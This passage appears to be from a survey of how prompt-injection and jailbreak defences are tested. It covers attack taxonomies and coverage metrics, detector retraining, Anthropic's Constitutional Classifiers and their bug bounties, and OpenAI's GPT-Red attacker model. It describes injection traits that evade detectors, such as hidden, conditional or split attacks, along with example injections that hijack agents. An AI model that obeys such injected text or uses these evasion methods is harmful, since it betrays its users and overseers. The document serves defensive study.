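Chang and colleagues classify each indirect injection along nine dimensions. Each dimension has two values, one of which is rarer in existing benchmarks.

| Dimension | More common value | Rarer value |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system trust the source? | No, such as a stranger's email | Yes, such as a colleague's email |
| How many pieces does the attack have? | One | Several, in different places |
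| Can the user see the text? | Yes | No, such as a comment in a web page's code |
| Could a person understand it on sight? | Yes | Only after decoding or translating it |
| Does it wait for a condition? | No | Yes, such as a certain request from the user |
| Does it change the agent's memory or settings? | No | Yes |
| Does it concern the subject of the user's task? | No | Yes |
| What does it try to change? | Which actions the agent takes | Only the content of an action or answer |
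| What happens to the user's task? | The attack disrupts it | The attack lets it finish |

The researchers included a dimension only if no other dimension expressed it and changing its value affected what a defence has to do. For example, some defences give the agent a dummy task to see whether the text diverts it, but a conditional injection stays inactive during that test. A detector that reads one page at a time may miss an attack split across two pages, because each half can look harmless.

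Several of these properties depend on information outside the injected text. The system's policy determines which sources are trusted, and the user's request determines what counts as on topic. A tester therefore has to record the task and the system's settings with every attack.

### Counting values and pairs

The simplest measure is the share of values that occur anywhere in the test set:

value coverage = values that occur in the test set / all values of all dimensions

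This can hide large gaps. Suppose a test set has only two attacks, one with the more common value on every dimension and one with the rarer value on every dimension. It contains all 18 values, so its value coverage is 100%. But it has no attack that is hidden and unconditional, or visible and conditional. A stricter measure counts values that occur together in the same attack:

pair coverage = pairs of values that occur together in some attack / all possible pairs

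A taxonomy with k dimensions of v values each has k(k − 1)/2 × v² pairs of values and v^k full combinations. Chang and colleagues' taxonomy has 144 pairs and 512 combinations. Each attack contains 36 pairs, one for every two dimensions, so the two attacks in the example cover 72 of the 144 pairs, or 50%.

Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests than covering every full combination. If each of the nine dimensions had five values, there would be 1,953,125 full combinations but only 900 pairs. Each test contains 36 pairs, so covering all 900 takes at least 900 / 36 = 25 tests. The real minimum is somewhat higher, because 25 tests would be enough only if every pair occurred exactly once, which is possible for at most six dimensions of five values.

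With two values per dimension, six well-chosen attacks can cover all 144 pairs if every combination is possible, but six attacks are far too few to measure recall. To get about 30 attacks for each pair, a tester would need around 120 well-balanced attacks with two values per dimension, or 750 with five. Even then, the recall estimate for each pair would be as imprecise as the estimate for a small attack family in a replay.

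The tester should also remove impossible pairs from the denominator. If an assistant has no memory or changeable settings, attacks that alter them are impossible. Removing that value takes out 16 pairs and leaves 128.

### Gaps in nine benchmarks

Chang and colleagues labelled the attacks in nine public benchmarks, including AgentDojo and *LLMail-Inject*. Together the benchmarks lacked 19 of the 144 pairs of values, or 13.2%. Fifteen of the missing pairs were among the 36 that combine two rarer values, and the other four were among the remaining 108.

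These figures combine all nine benchmarks, and a team that tests its detector on only one will usually cover much less. Most of the benchmarks consist mainly of visible, one-piece, readable, unconditional attacks that don't target the agent's memory. The rarer values come largely from specialised benchmarks, such as one for attacks on memory and another for attacks in several pieces.

A dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage. *LLMail-Inject* has 208,095 distinct attacks, but they pursue the attacker's goals in only four scenarios, and the researchers labelled the scenarios instead of the individual messages. This may understate the contest's variety, since Damianakis and Psounis found disguised or encoded text in most of the entries they sampled. The audit also gave encoded attacks special treatment, on the grounds that a tester can easily encode an existing attack. Some pairs may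 therefore be absent from every benchmark even though the audit doesn't list them as missing.

### Writing the missing cases

To fill gaps, Chang and colleagues give a language model an existing attack, its labels and the labels they want. The model makes the smallest changes that produce the new labels, or reports that the system can't support them. For example, it doesn't write an attack on memory for an agent that has none. A separate program handles encoding. The labelling system then checks whether the new attack has the requested properties. As in SESG, the check uses the same definitions as the generator, including any errors in them.

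The researchers tested this on the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office suite, with one randomly chosen attack for each. They asked GPT-5.6-Terra for variants that were conditional, on topic and aimed only at content. It produced 35 acceptable variants on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts. They then ran each original and generated attack once against several agents and defences. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 40 for two of the models.

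| Attacks and defence | GPT-5.6-Luna | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no added defence | 0 | 2 |
| Generated, no added defence | 7 | 10 |
| Generated, MELON | 8 | 8 |
| Generated, DeBERTa detector | 3 | 5 |
| Generated, PromptArmor | 3 | 2 |
| Generated, CaMeL | 1 | 1 |

MELON compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task, and PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove injections. On a third model, GPT-4o mini, successful attacks rose from 0 to 18 without an added defence. On SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, they rose from 0 to 7.

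For GPT-5.6-Luna, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 0 against 7 less than 2% of the time. However, the researchers chose this model partly because no original attack succeeded against it, so its result could only get worse. Most of the differences between defences are too small to interpret. Eight attacks succeeded against MELON and seven with no defence, a difference of one attack, and seven successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 32%.

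The experiment also doesn't show which property made the attacks work, because all three changed at once. Chang and colleagues call the results descriptive comparisons, because the generated cases can differ from the originals in the user's task, the attacker's goal and the test for success. Making an attack content-only can also turn it into a milder request, which a model may be more likely to follow. In one published example, the original attack is meant to email all the user's files to an outsider, while the content-only variant only adds a contact address to the reply.

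These attack success rates are a poor measure of the DeBERTa detector's recall because GPT-5.6-Luna resisted 33 of the 40 generated attacks without any detector. Three attacks succeeded with each defense, but the agent completed only 40% of the users' tasks with the DeBERTa detector, compared with 90% with PromptArmor.

### A four-category list in a training loop

A taxonomy can also show which kinds of attack a detector's synthetic training data lacks. Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, use four categories: role play, disguising the objective, obfuscation and "other". They started with about 4,500 malicious prompts and set 1,000 aside for testing. GPT-4o then wrote each new attack from five examples. In some runs, the examples included attacks that the detector had missed in the previous round. Some runs also paraphrased the prompts or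 changed their punctuation and format.

The detector, a public classifier from ProtectAI, initially classified 95.9% of the generated and benign prompts correctly. When only missed attacks were used as examples and paraphrasing was on, accuracy fell to 37.0% after one round and 31.8% after ten. The researchers describe this mainly as evasion, but half the prompts were benign and they had paraphrased those too, so some of the fall could have come from false alarms.

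Their results on the separate test set support this explanation. The table shows the percentage of prompts classified correctly before and after five rounds of one of the best training methods. The last two columns are for the same test set with every type of rewriting applied.

| Category | Original detector | Retrained | Original detector, rewritten prompts | Retrained, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
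| Benign | 70.4% | 90.3% | 27.6% | 90.3% |
| Obfuscation | 92.8% | 99.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% |
| Disguised objective | 95.3% | 96.6% | 97.3% | 91.3% |
| Other | 94.5% | 95.3% | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| Role play | 97.6% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 88.2% |

Rewriting hardly changed the original detector's recall, but it raised the false-positive rate from 30% to 72%. Retraining cut the false-positive rate to about 10% with or without rewriting, but it raised the miss rate on rewritten attacks from 8% to 18% for the "other" category and from 2% to 12% for role play. The paper compares the detectors without matching their thresholds, so the retrained one may just flag less. The paper also gives identical category results for two training methods with different overall accuracy. At least one set must be wrong, so the figures should be read with some caution.

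Overall accuracy on the test set rose from 82.1% to between 92.8% and 94.4% after ten rounds, depending on the method. The best method that used missed attacks as examples reached 94.4%, only slightly above the 94.1% from paraphrasing alone. The main advantage of using missed attacks was speed, since plain generation had brought no improvement by round five and took ten rounds to reach 92.8%.

The generated labels are also uncertain. In the first batch, 65% of the prompts got the lowest possible score for producing a harmful response, either because GPT-4o refused or because the prompt was harmless. The paper gives the cutoff for keeping a prompt as 2 in one place and 1 in another, and a cutoff of 1 would keep every prompt.

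The four categories show that the retrained detector lost recall on rewritten "other" attacks, but not which techniques it missed more often. A tester would have to divide the "other" category further to find out.

### Different lists, different percentages

PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, classifies attacks only by how the attacker constructs the text. Its six classes are based on what the attacker changes: the instruction itself, the apparent source, how readable the text is, the reason to comply, the situation the model should imagine, or the form of the answer. These classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 more specific forms. One attack can belong to several classes.

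Damianakis and Psounis count a class as covered if at least 5% of a benchmark's attack templates use it. By that measure, four common agent benchmarks cover two to four of the six classes, and none has a template that changes the imagined situation. ASB's 2,000 templates cover only two classes, while an early collection of 20 templates covers all six.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi et al., 2026) draws its taxonomy from 932 papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the attacks, and the researchers sorted them into 507 types. Sorting is necessary because papers use different names for the same technique. GCG, the automated search for jailbreak text, appeared under 29 names, so counting names would exaggerate coverage.

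The researchers then placed the 507 types on a grid with four rows for the attacker's target and six columns for the technique. HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, covers four of the 24 cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two other cells. The three benchmarks together cover six cells, or 25%, and three more jailbreak benchmarks add none. None of the six covers attacks that disrupt a service, for instance by making a model generate huge amounts of text.

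The same three benchmarks score about 80% if each cell is weighted by the number of attack types in it, because most of the 507 types fall in the cells that HarmBench covers. But this treats a whole cell as covered if a benchmark tests anything in it. HarmBench has 18 attack methods, which can match at most 18 of the 507 types, or less than 4%. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure, arguing that weighting by attack types mixes up how much researchers have studied a threat with how important it is.

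Some of the empty cells don't matter for a detector. One column includes attacks that alter a model's internal activations, which may involve no suspicious text for a detector to read. Leaving out that column reduces the total to 20 cells and changes the coverage to 30%.

Measured coverage depends heavily on the list used. AgentDojo covers four of PIAtlas's six classes (67%) but only two of the grid's 24 cells (8%), so neither percentage means much unless the list is named.

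### Coverage beside attack success

Attack success rates don't show how many different techniques worked. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) argues that testers should also report coverage, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. A test that covers only some techniques can't make a detector's worst case look worse than it is, but it will make it look better if it leaves out the technique the detector handles worst.

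One cited test gave an adaptive attacker 150 attempts per scenario against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The attacker failed in 60% of scenarios when it used a general search, but in only 36% when it had to use fake conversation turns. The general search had evidently not made full use of that technique, so an adaptive attacker won't necessarily find the weakest point.

ASPIRE, a system for testing agents, counts distinct vulnerabilities. A search that kept refining successful attacks had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 vulnerabilities. A search that kept trying new kinds of attack had a success rate of 40.0% but found 81. The ranking of defences also depended on whether they were judged by attack success rate or by vulnerabilities removed. Of the three defences tested, the detector PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, but MELON removed 18.8% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard.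 None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

Coverage in *AUTOPI*, however, counts a technique only if at least one attack using it succeeds. A low figure could mean that the tester tried few techniques or that the target resisted most of them. Reporting the techniques tried separately from those that worked would distinguish these cases. Damianakis and Psounis also use their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, both to guide their attacker and to score it against rivals, which gives their attacker an advantage on that measure.

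### Dimensions missing from the list

A test set can cover every category in a taxonomy and still lack an important kind of attack because the taxonomy leaves it out. Comparing taxonomies reveals such gaps. Chang and colleagues' nine dimensions don't include the reason an attack gives for complying, so a test set could cover all 144 pairs with blunt commands and have no attack that impersonates the user's boss. PIAtlas includes impersonation but leaves out delivery, so a set that covers all of its techniques might have no text hidden in a web page's code. Damianakis and Psounis say that in many of the 13 real incidents they examined, the decisive trick was in the delivery.

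None of the 507 types falls in the grid's cell for stealing information through indirect injection, although InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test it. The types and the benchmarks were apparently sorted by different rules. Even with fixed rules, two people who labelled the same 115 attacks chose the same cell only 86% of the time.

The main reply to this objection is that a published list makes its omissions visible, so others can correct them. The same gaps are harder to find in a benchmark without one. Chang and colleagues say their list is incomplete and suggest adding the medium that carries the attack, such as an image or audio, and whether the attack spreads between agents. They also ask benchmark authors to state which combinations they left out and why. Iyer and colleagues released their list for others to extend. They added 106 of its 507 types themselves because no paper in their collection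 described them.

Damianakis and Psounis set conditions for adding a class, including that the new kind of attack must appear in at least three independent sources. They also compared PIAtlas with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes, and none required a seventh class. But they judged the matches themselves and set aside 709 of the categories, nearly half, as not about construction. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the six classes cover how attackers construct text, but it doesn't show that testers need to consider only construction.

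Publication helps most with gaps that a reader can recognise. A missing dimension is harder to notice than a missing value because it leaves no empty cell. For example, an injection in an audio file still gets a value on each of the nine dimensions and looks fully classified. The detector's mistakes can help reveal a missing dimension. If the detector catches half of the attacks with identical labels and misses the other half, and repeated runs give the same verdicts, the two halves must differ in something that the labels don't record. Reading them side by side may show the difference, such as that the detector missed all the attacks in one language.

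## Constitutional Classifiers under synthetic tests and human attack

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a list of kinds of content, rather than kinds of attack as in a taxonomy such as PIAtlas. The list, called a constitution, describes in plain language what the main model may and may not discuss. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompting strategies that get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a subject. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested the classifiers on thousands of generated attacks and also paid people to break them, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared.

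### From a written policy to training data

The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Its list of permitted content is much longer. It covers school chemistry, cooking and cleaning products, and even harmful requests on other subjects, such as phishing scams, because this detector only has to catch chemical weapons. The researchers turn the two lists into training data in four steps:

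1. A language model without training to refuse writes questions for every category, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them.
2. Another language model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Programs and language models vary the text. They translate it, paraphrase it, change the developer's instructions around it, rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine these changes.
4. The researchers add harmless questions and replies collected from contractors.

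The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one. The classifiers were much less robust without the examples generated from the permitted list, probably because they could no longer separate harmful from harmless text well enough at the required false-positive rate.

The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to read the whole prompt and complete a sentence with a verdict. The output classifier scores the reply after every token, so it can stop a reply partway through. Its training labels apply only to whole replies, so the training compares the prediction at each position with the label for the full reply:

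loss = λ × next-token loss + sum over positions t of the cross-entropy between the label and p(t)

p(t) = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × highest score up to t

s(t) is the score at position t, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes most. The next-token loss keeps the classifier close to ordinary language modelling, and λ sets its weight. At first ω is zero and every position contributes its own score, which keeps training stable. By three quarters of the way through training, ω has risen to one, and from then on the highest score counts. This matches live use, where a single score above the threshold ends the reply.

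### Eighty-six per cent to under five

For the synthetic test, the researchers trained both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and used them to protect the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They created attacks by combining ten questions about chemical weapons with published jailbreak techniques, new techniques from Anthropic's testers, and text transformations. They discarded attacks that failed on a model without safety training, a validity check that CAPTURE lacked. A held-out set of 5,681 attacks used techniques and transformations that had not been used to vary the training data.

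Attacks succeeded 86% of the time on the model alone and less than 5% with the classifiers. Anthropic's announcement of the paper reports a 4.4% success rate with the classifiers, but for 10,000 generated prompts.

Both percentages are attack success rates measured on whole replies, but a live user sees a reply as it is generated. When the researchers cut blocked replies at the point where the output classifier would have stopped them, 117 of 10,000 attempts had already produced harmful material, which would add about one percentage point to the success rate. The researchers also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms. If they used the held-out attacks to make that choice, the result is somewhat optimistic.

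The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. How often they blocked harmless requests depended heavily on the subject:

| Harmless requests | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38% more than the model alone |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% more than the model alone |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.5% |
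| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark | 26.05% |

Anthropic describes the 0.38% increase in refusals as not statistically significant. But if the model's own replies stay the same, adding classifiers can only increase refusals, so only the size of the increase is in doubt. The measured increase is 19 conversations in 5,000, which is compatible with a true increase of between about 0.2% and 0.6%. A chemistry student would notice the classifiers much more often than these averages suggest.

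### The prototype's bug bounty

The human tests covered different versions of the system, so their results don't form a single series.

| | Prototype's bug bounty | Public demonstration | Successor's human tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active | 339 | Not reported |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Questions to answer with one strategy | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 | 0 |

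Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attacks, based on usage logs, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the prototype to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

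Nobody managed this, though nine reports answered more than six questions at that level of detail. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. One report first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it had benefited from a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

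The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so its resistance to attack is little evidence of how well a detector that a company could use would perform. The scoring was also imperfect, because a language model compared each answer with a checklist taken from an unguarded model's answers, and most of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in this checklist. The researchers judged many of those answers much less useful than their scores implied.

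Constitutional Classifiers also reports the results of replaying a random tenth of the bounty's prompts against other configurations. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. The rate was 14% with safety training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. A log of attacks on a strong defence can therefore consist largely of attacks that rarely work on any model. The drop to 0.5% is from a baseline of 14%, far below the 86% in the synthetic test.

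An improved version of the classifiers did even better on this replay and refused only about 1.74% of traffic. But the participants had never attacked the improved version, and the researchers warn that the result may not be fully representative.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic put a newer version online for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons arranged as levels. By Anthropic's count, 339 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. A chart in its announcement shows 339 people passing the first level, so more people may have taken part.

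Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's strategy was borderline. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their jailbreaks didn't meet the demonstration's definition of universal. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later described the universal jailbreak as coming from a bug bounty, which makes the demonstration easy to confuse with the prototype's bug bounty.

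The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker without expertise would have trouble judging this. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a live service it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the classifiers.

### One success inside a low average

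The synthetic test and the demonstration gave such different impressions partly because they measured different quantities. Suppose a test combines 1,000 attack strategies with ten questions to make 10,000 prompts. Let s(a, q) be 1 if strategy a gets an answer to question q, and 0 otherwise.

average success = sum of s(a, q) over all strategies and questions / 10,000

worst case = the highest share of questions that any one strategy answers

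An average success rate of 4.4% means 440 successes in 10,000 attempts. The highest success rate for any single strategy could be 10%, if 440 strategies each work on one of the ten questions, or 100%, if 44 strategies each work on all ten. If a strategy that failed on every question became a universal jailbreak that worked on all ten, the average would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

Testers can find the worst case in synthetic results by grouping them by strategy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues did something close to this and found that no single text transformation got answers to all ten questions. But the worst case among the tested strategies is only a lower limit on the true worst case, because people in the demonstration could change their approach after every failure and needed to find only one strategy outside the generated set.

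The synthetic test also required an answer to cover roughly a quarter of the points that an unguarded model covers, while the bounty required half. A single success in the synthetic test was therefore much easier than a universal jailbreak.

The demand for a universal jailbreak is open to dispute. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, objected that a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would also reveal concerning gaps. The researchers' reason for the stricter criterion is that a person without expertise needs help with every step of a complex process. They illustrate this with a simple model in which each step succeeds 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. If an attacker gets full detail for 60% of steps and half for the rest, the average chance per step is:

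0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over ten steps, the chance of completing the process is 0.77^10, or about 7%, compared with 60% when every step has full detail. The researchers chose the per-step probabilities themselves, and the model assumes independent steps with no second attempts. In reality, someone could ask again after a failure, so the model may underestimate how useful partial jailbreaks are.

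Partial successes are useful to a tester because they show differences that a count of universal jailbreaks would hide. In the bounty, the hardest question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30.

### What the successor changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports further human attacks on the old design, which used separate input and output classifiers. The attacks showed that both classifiers could miss a prompt and reply that look harmless separately but are harmful together. The researchers therefore replaced the two with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the prompt as the model writes it.

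This increased the computation required by half, so the next version used two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and sends about a tenth of them to a more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't block the user.

The final system replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations. The model has to compute these activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines two scores:

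final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

To choose among designs, the researchers replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attackers, none of whose exchanges had been in the training data. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and combining it with a small classifier reduced this rate. But the researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the same attacks, so the advantage of the combination may be slightly overstated.

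People then attacked each complete system. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning strategies that got the system to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak got answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Added computing cost, old design = 100 | Refusals on live traffic |
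|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and easy to verify, but the size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05%. The old design's rate in the newer paper is 0.073%, and against that baseline the drop is about a third. The two-stage system had a lower refusal rate than the final one.

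### How much the successor's tests can show

The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, at 0.005 per thousand attempts (one vulnerability) compared with 0.019 (thirteen) for the old design. If the two systems were equally easy to break and the fourteen vulnerabilities fell at random among the attempts, the final system would have one or none about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance would produce a result that favourable less than 5% of the time. This is some evidence that reading prompt and reply together helps, but it doesn't show which newer system is most robust.

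Even these calculations are generous, because attempts by the same person aren't independent. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the maximum reward to $35,000 and giving participants sample questions with their scoring criteria. The main model behind the classifiers changed too.

The absence of a universal jailbreak is even weaker evidence. Participants in the demonstration found one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,736 hours would produce 0.47 on average, and the chance of finding none would be e^(−0.47), or 63%. So even if the final system were no harder to break than the one in the demonstration, testers would probably have found none. The calculation wrongly treats every hour as equally productive, since a few skilled people may account for most discoveries.

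Results for the two-stage system varied with who was attacking it. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, whose figures match the two-stage system, reports that no attack got answers to all eight questions across more than 560,000 queries. However, a footnote in the full paper reports that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers can automate more of the search with a model trained to generate prompt injections, such as GPT-Red.

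UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, also reports universal jailbreaks against deployed Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic has continued to pay people to look for such jailbreaks. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a bounty on an updated version of the classifiers before its release, and the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers systems already in use.

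The definition of "universal" still affects how people interpret the findings, because a model with no known universal jailbreak can still have a jailbreak serious enough to concern a government. Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic continued to claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model. The company classified a jailbreak that had prompted a US government response as potentially narrow.

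## GPT-Red, a model trained to generate prompt injections

A fixed set of generated attacks can't adapt after a failure the way the people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers could, so OpenAI has trained language models that can. OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), presents the newest of these models, which writes prompt injections, tries them on a target model and revises them.

### The attacker for ChatGPT Atlas

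Companies were already using language models for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its flaws. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that these automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Prompt injections were especially hard to automate. According to *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), attackers' goals vary so much that no single grader can judge them all.

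GPT-Red's forerunner attacked ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that clicks and types for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the attacker drafted an injection and sent it to a simulator, which ran the agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker could revise the draft several times before submitting it. OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a reward. This suits long attacks because the reward can come at the end, after dozens of steps. In one example, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an injected email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the CEO instead.

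OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The post gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how much the update helped.

### The training loop

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, the paper behind the July announcement, describe the newer attacker's training. Each round has seven steps:

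1. The training program picks a task, such as searching a user's email, and a defender, the model that will carry it out.
2. It fixes what the attacker may change, usually one tool response or a few unprotected files, and what counts as success, such as sending simulated private data to an outsider.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits one.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack stays within the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
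5. The defender does its task with the submitted attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender must complete the task, since it could otherwise resist every emailed injection by ignoring all email. This requirement works like a limit on a detector's false positives. OpenAI says the training did not affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities, but its announcement does not report how often the model wrongly refuses requests.

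GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, an amount few testers could afford.

### What training adds to attacks that people design

In CAPTURE, people chose the techniques in advance, and Chang and colleagues specified the properties of each new attack. GPT-Red chooses its own technique and switches to another when the first stops working. In a smaller experiment on direct injections, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one strategy, then rose as the attacker found another. Defenders trained this way became more robust than defenders trained against a fixed language model, even when that model could test its drafts on them.

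GPT-Red also found a class of injection that OpenAI's researchers had not seen before, so a trained attacker can evidently find techniques that nobody gave it. However, MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an outside team came up with a very similar attack around the same time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public red-teaming contest in which contestants also used a strategy of this kind. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies the paper identifies.

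Two smaller tests used scenarios outside GPT-Red's training. In the first, GPT-Red tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. GPT-5.5, with the same tools, did about as well on the easy scenarios but stalled on the hard ones, while GPT-Red kept making progress. In the second, GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live system to cut a price to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

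### Eighty-four per cent against thirteen

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios came from an internal copy of the public contest. In the original contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They could see the whole conversation before writing an injection, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid it from the user.

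The 13% doesn't match either of the contest's own measures, since no model failed on more than 8.5% of attempts and people broke every model in at least 35% of the scenarios. Wallace and colleagues describe their measure as an average attack success rate, so the 13% is probably an average over individual human attacks rather than the share of scenarios that somebody eventually broke. If it is, part of the gap between GPT-Red and the human attackers comes from comparing single attacks with the result of a search, because GPT-Red could test many drafts on GPT-5.1 before submitting one. The settings may also have differed, since the contest turned off GPT-5.1's reasoning and OpenAI usually tests at a high reasoning level.

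GPT-5.5 is a fairer comparison because GPT-Red's training started from it. With a single attack and no access to the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red's lead over the human red-teamers therefore comes partly from access to the target and partly from training. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

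### Different failure rates for the same model

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, whose flagship version is called Sol. The company reports that Sol failed one-sixth as often on its hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model from four months earlier. The announcement doesn't name the older model. It also doesn't give either failure rate, so the drop could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%.

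Other tests of GPT-5.6 gave very different failure rates:

| Attacks | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the contest scenarios | 3.77% |
| Known injections in search results and function calls | 9.0% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
| Attacks, datasets and a whole domain kept out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |
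| Human attacks from the contest, replayed | 0% |

GPT-Red found some indirect injections that worked on GPT-5.6, in scenarios modelled on the contest used for the replay. The replay alone would suggest that such injections no longer work, because its one apparent success was a grading error.

The success rates in the first two rows may understate GPT-Red's strength, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) divides successes by total queries to the defender. If GPT-Red made 25 queries in each of 40 scenarios and succeeded once in each, it would have broken every scenario, but its success rate would be 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and the 84% for GPT-5.1 therefore measure different things, and the difference between them doesn't show how much the model improved.

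Small rates also add up, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0377)^15 = 44%

Repeated attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure is probably lower.

These are all OpenAI's own measurements, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) says independent testing is still needed. One outside comparison shows almost no gain. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results, apparently from Anthropic, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, its own Claude Opus 5 did best at 2.0%, and its attacks and settings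 may have differed from OpenAI's. Still, the drop would probably be larger if GPT-5.6 had become much more robust to indirect injections in general.

### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies because it was rewarded only for success. If one technique succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, such an attacker does best by always using the first.

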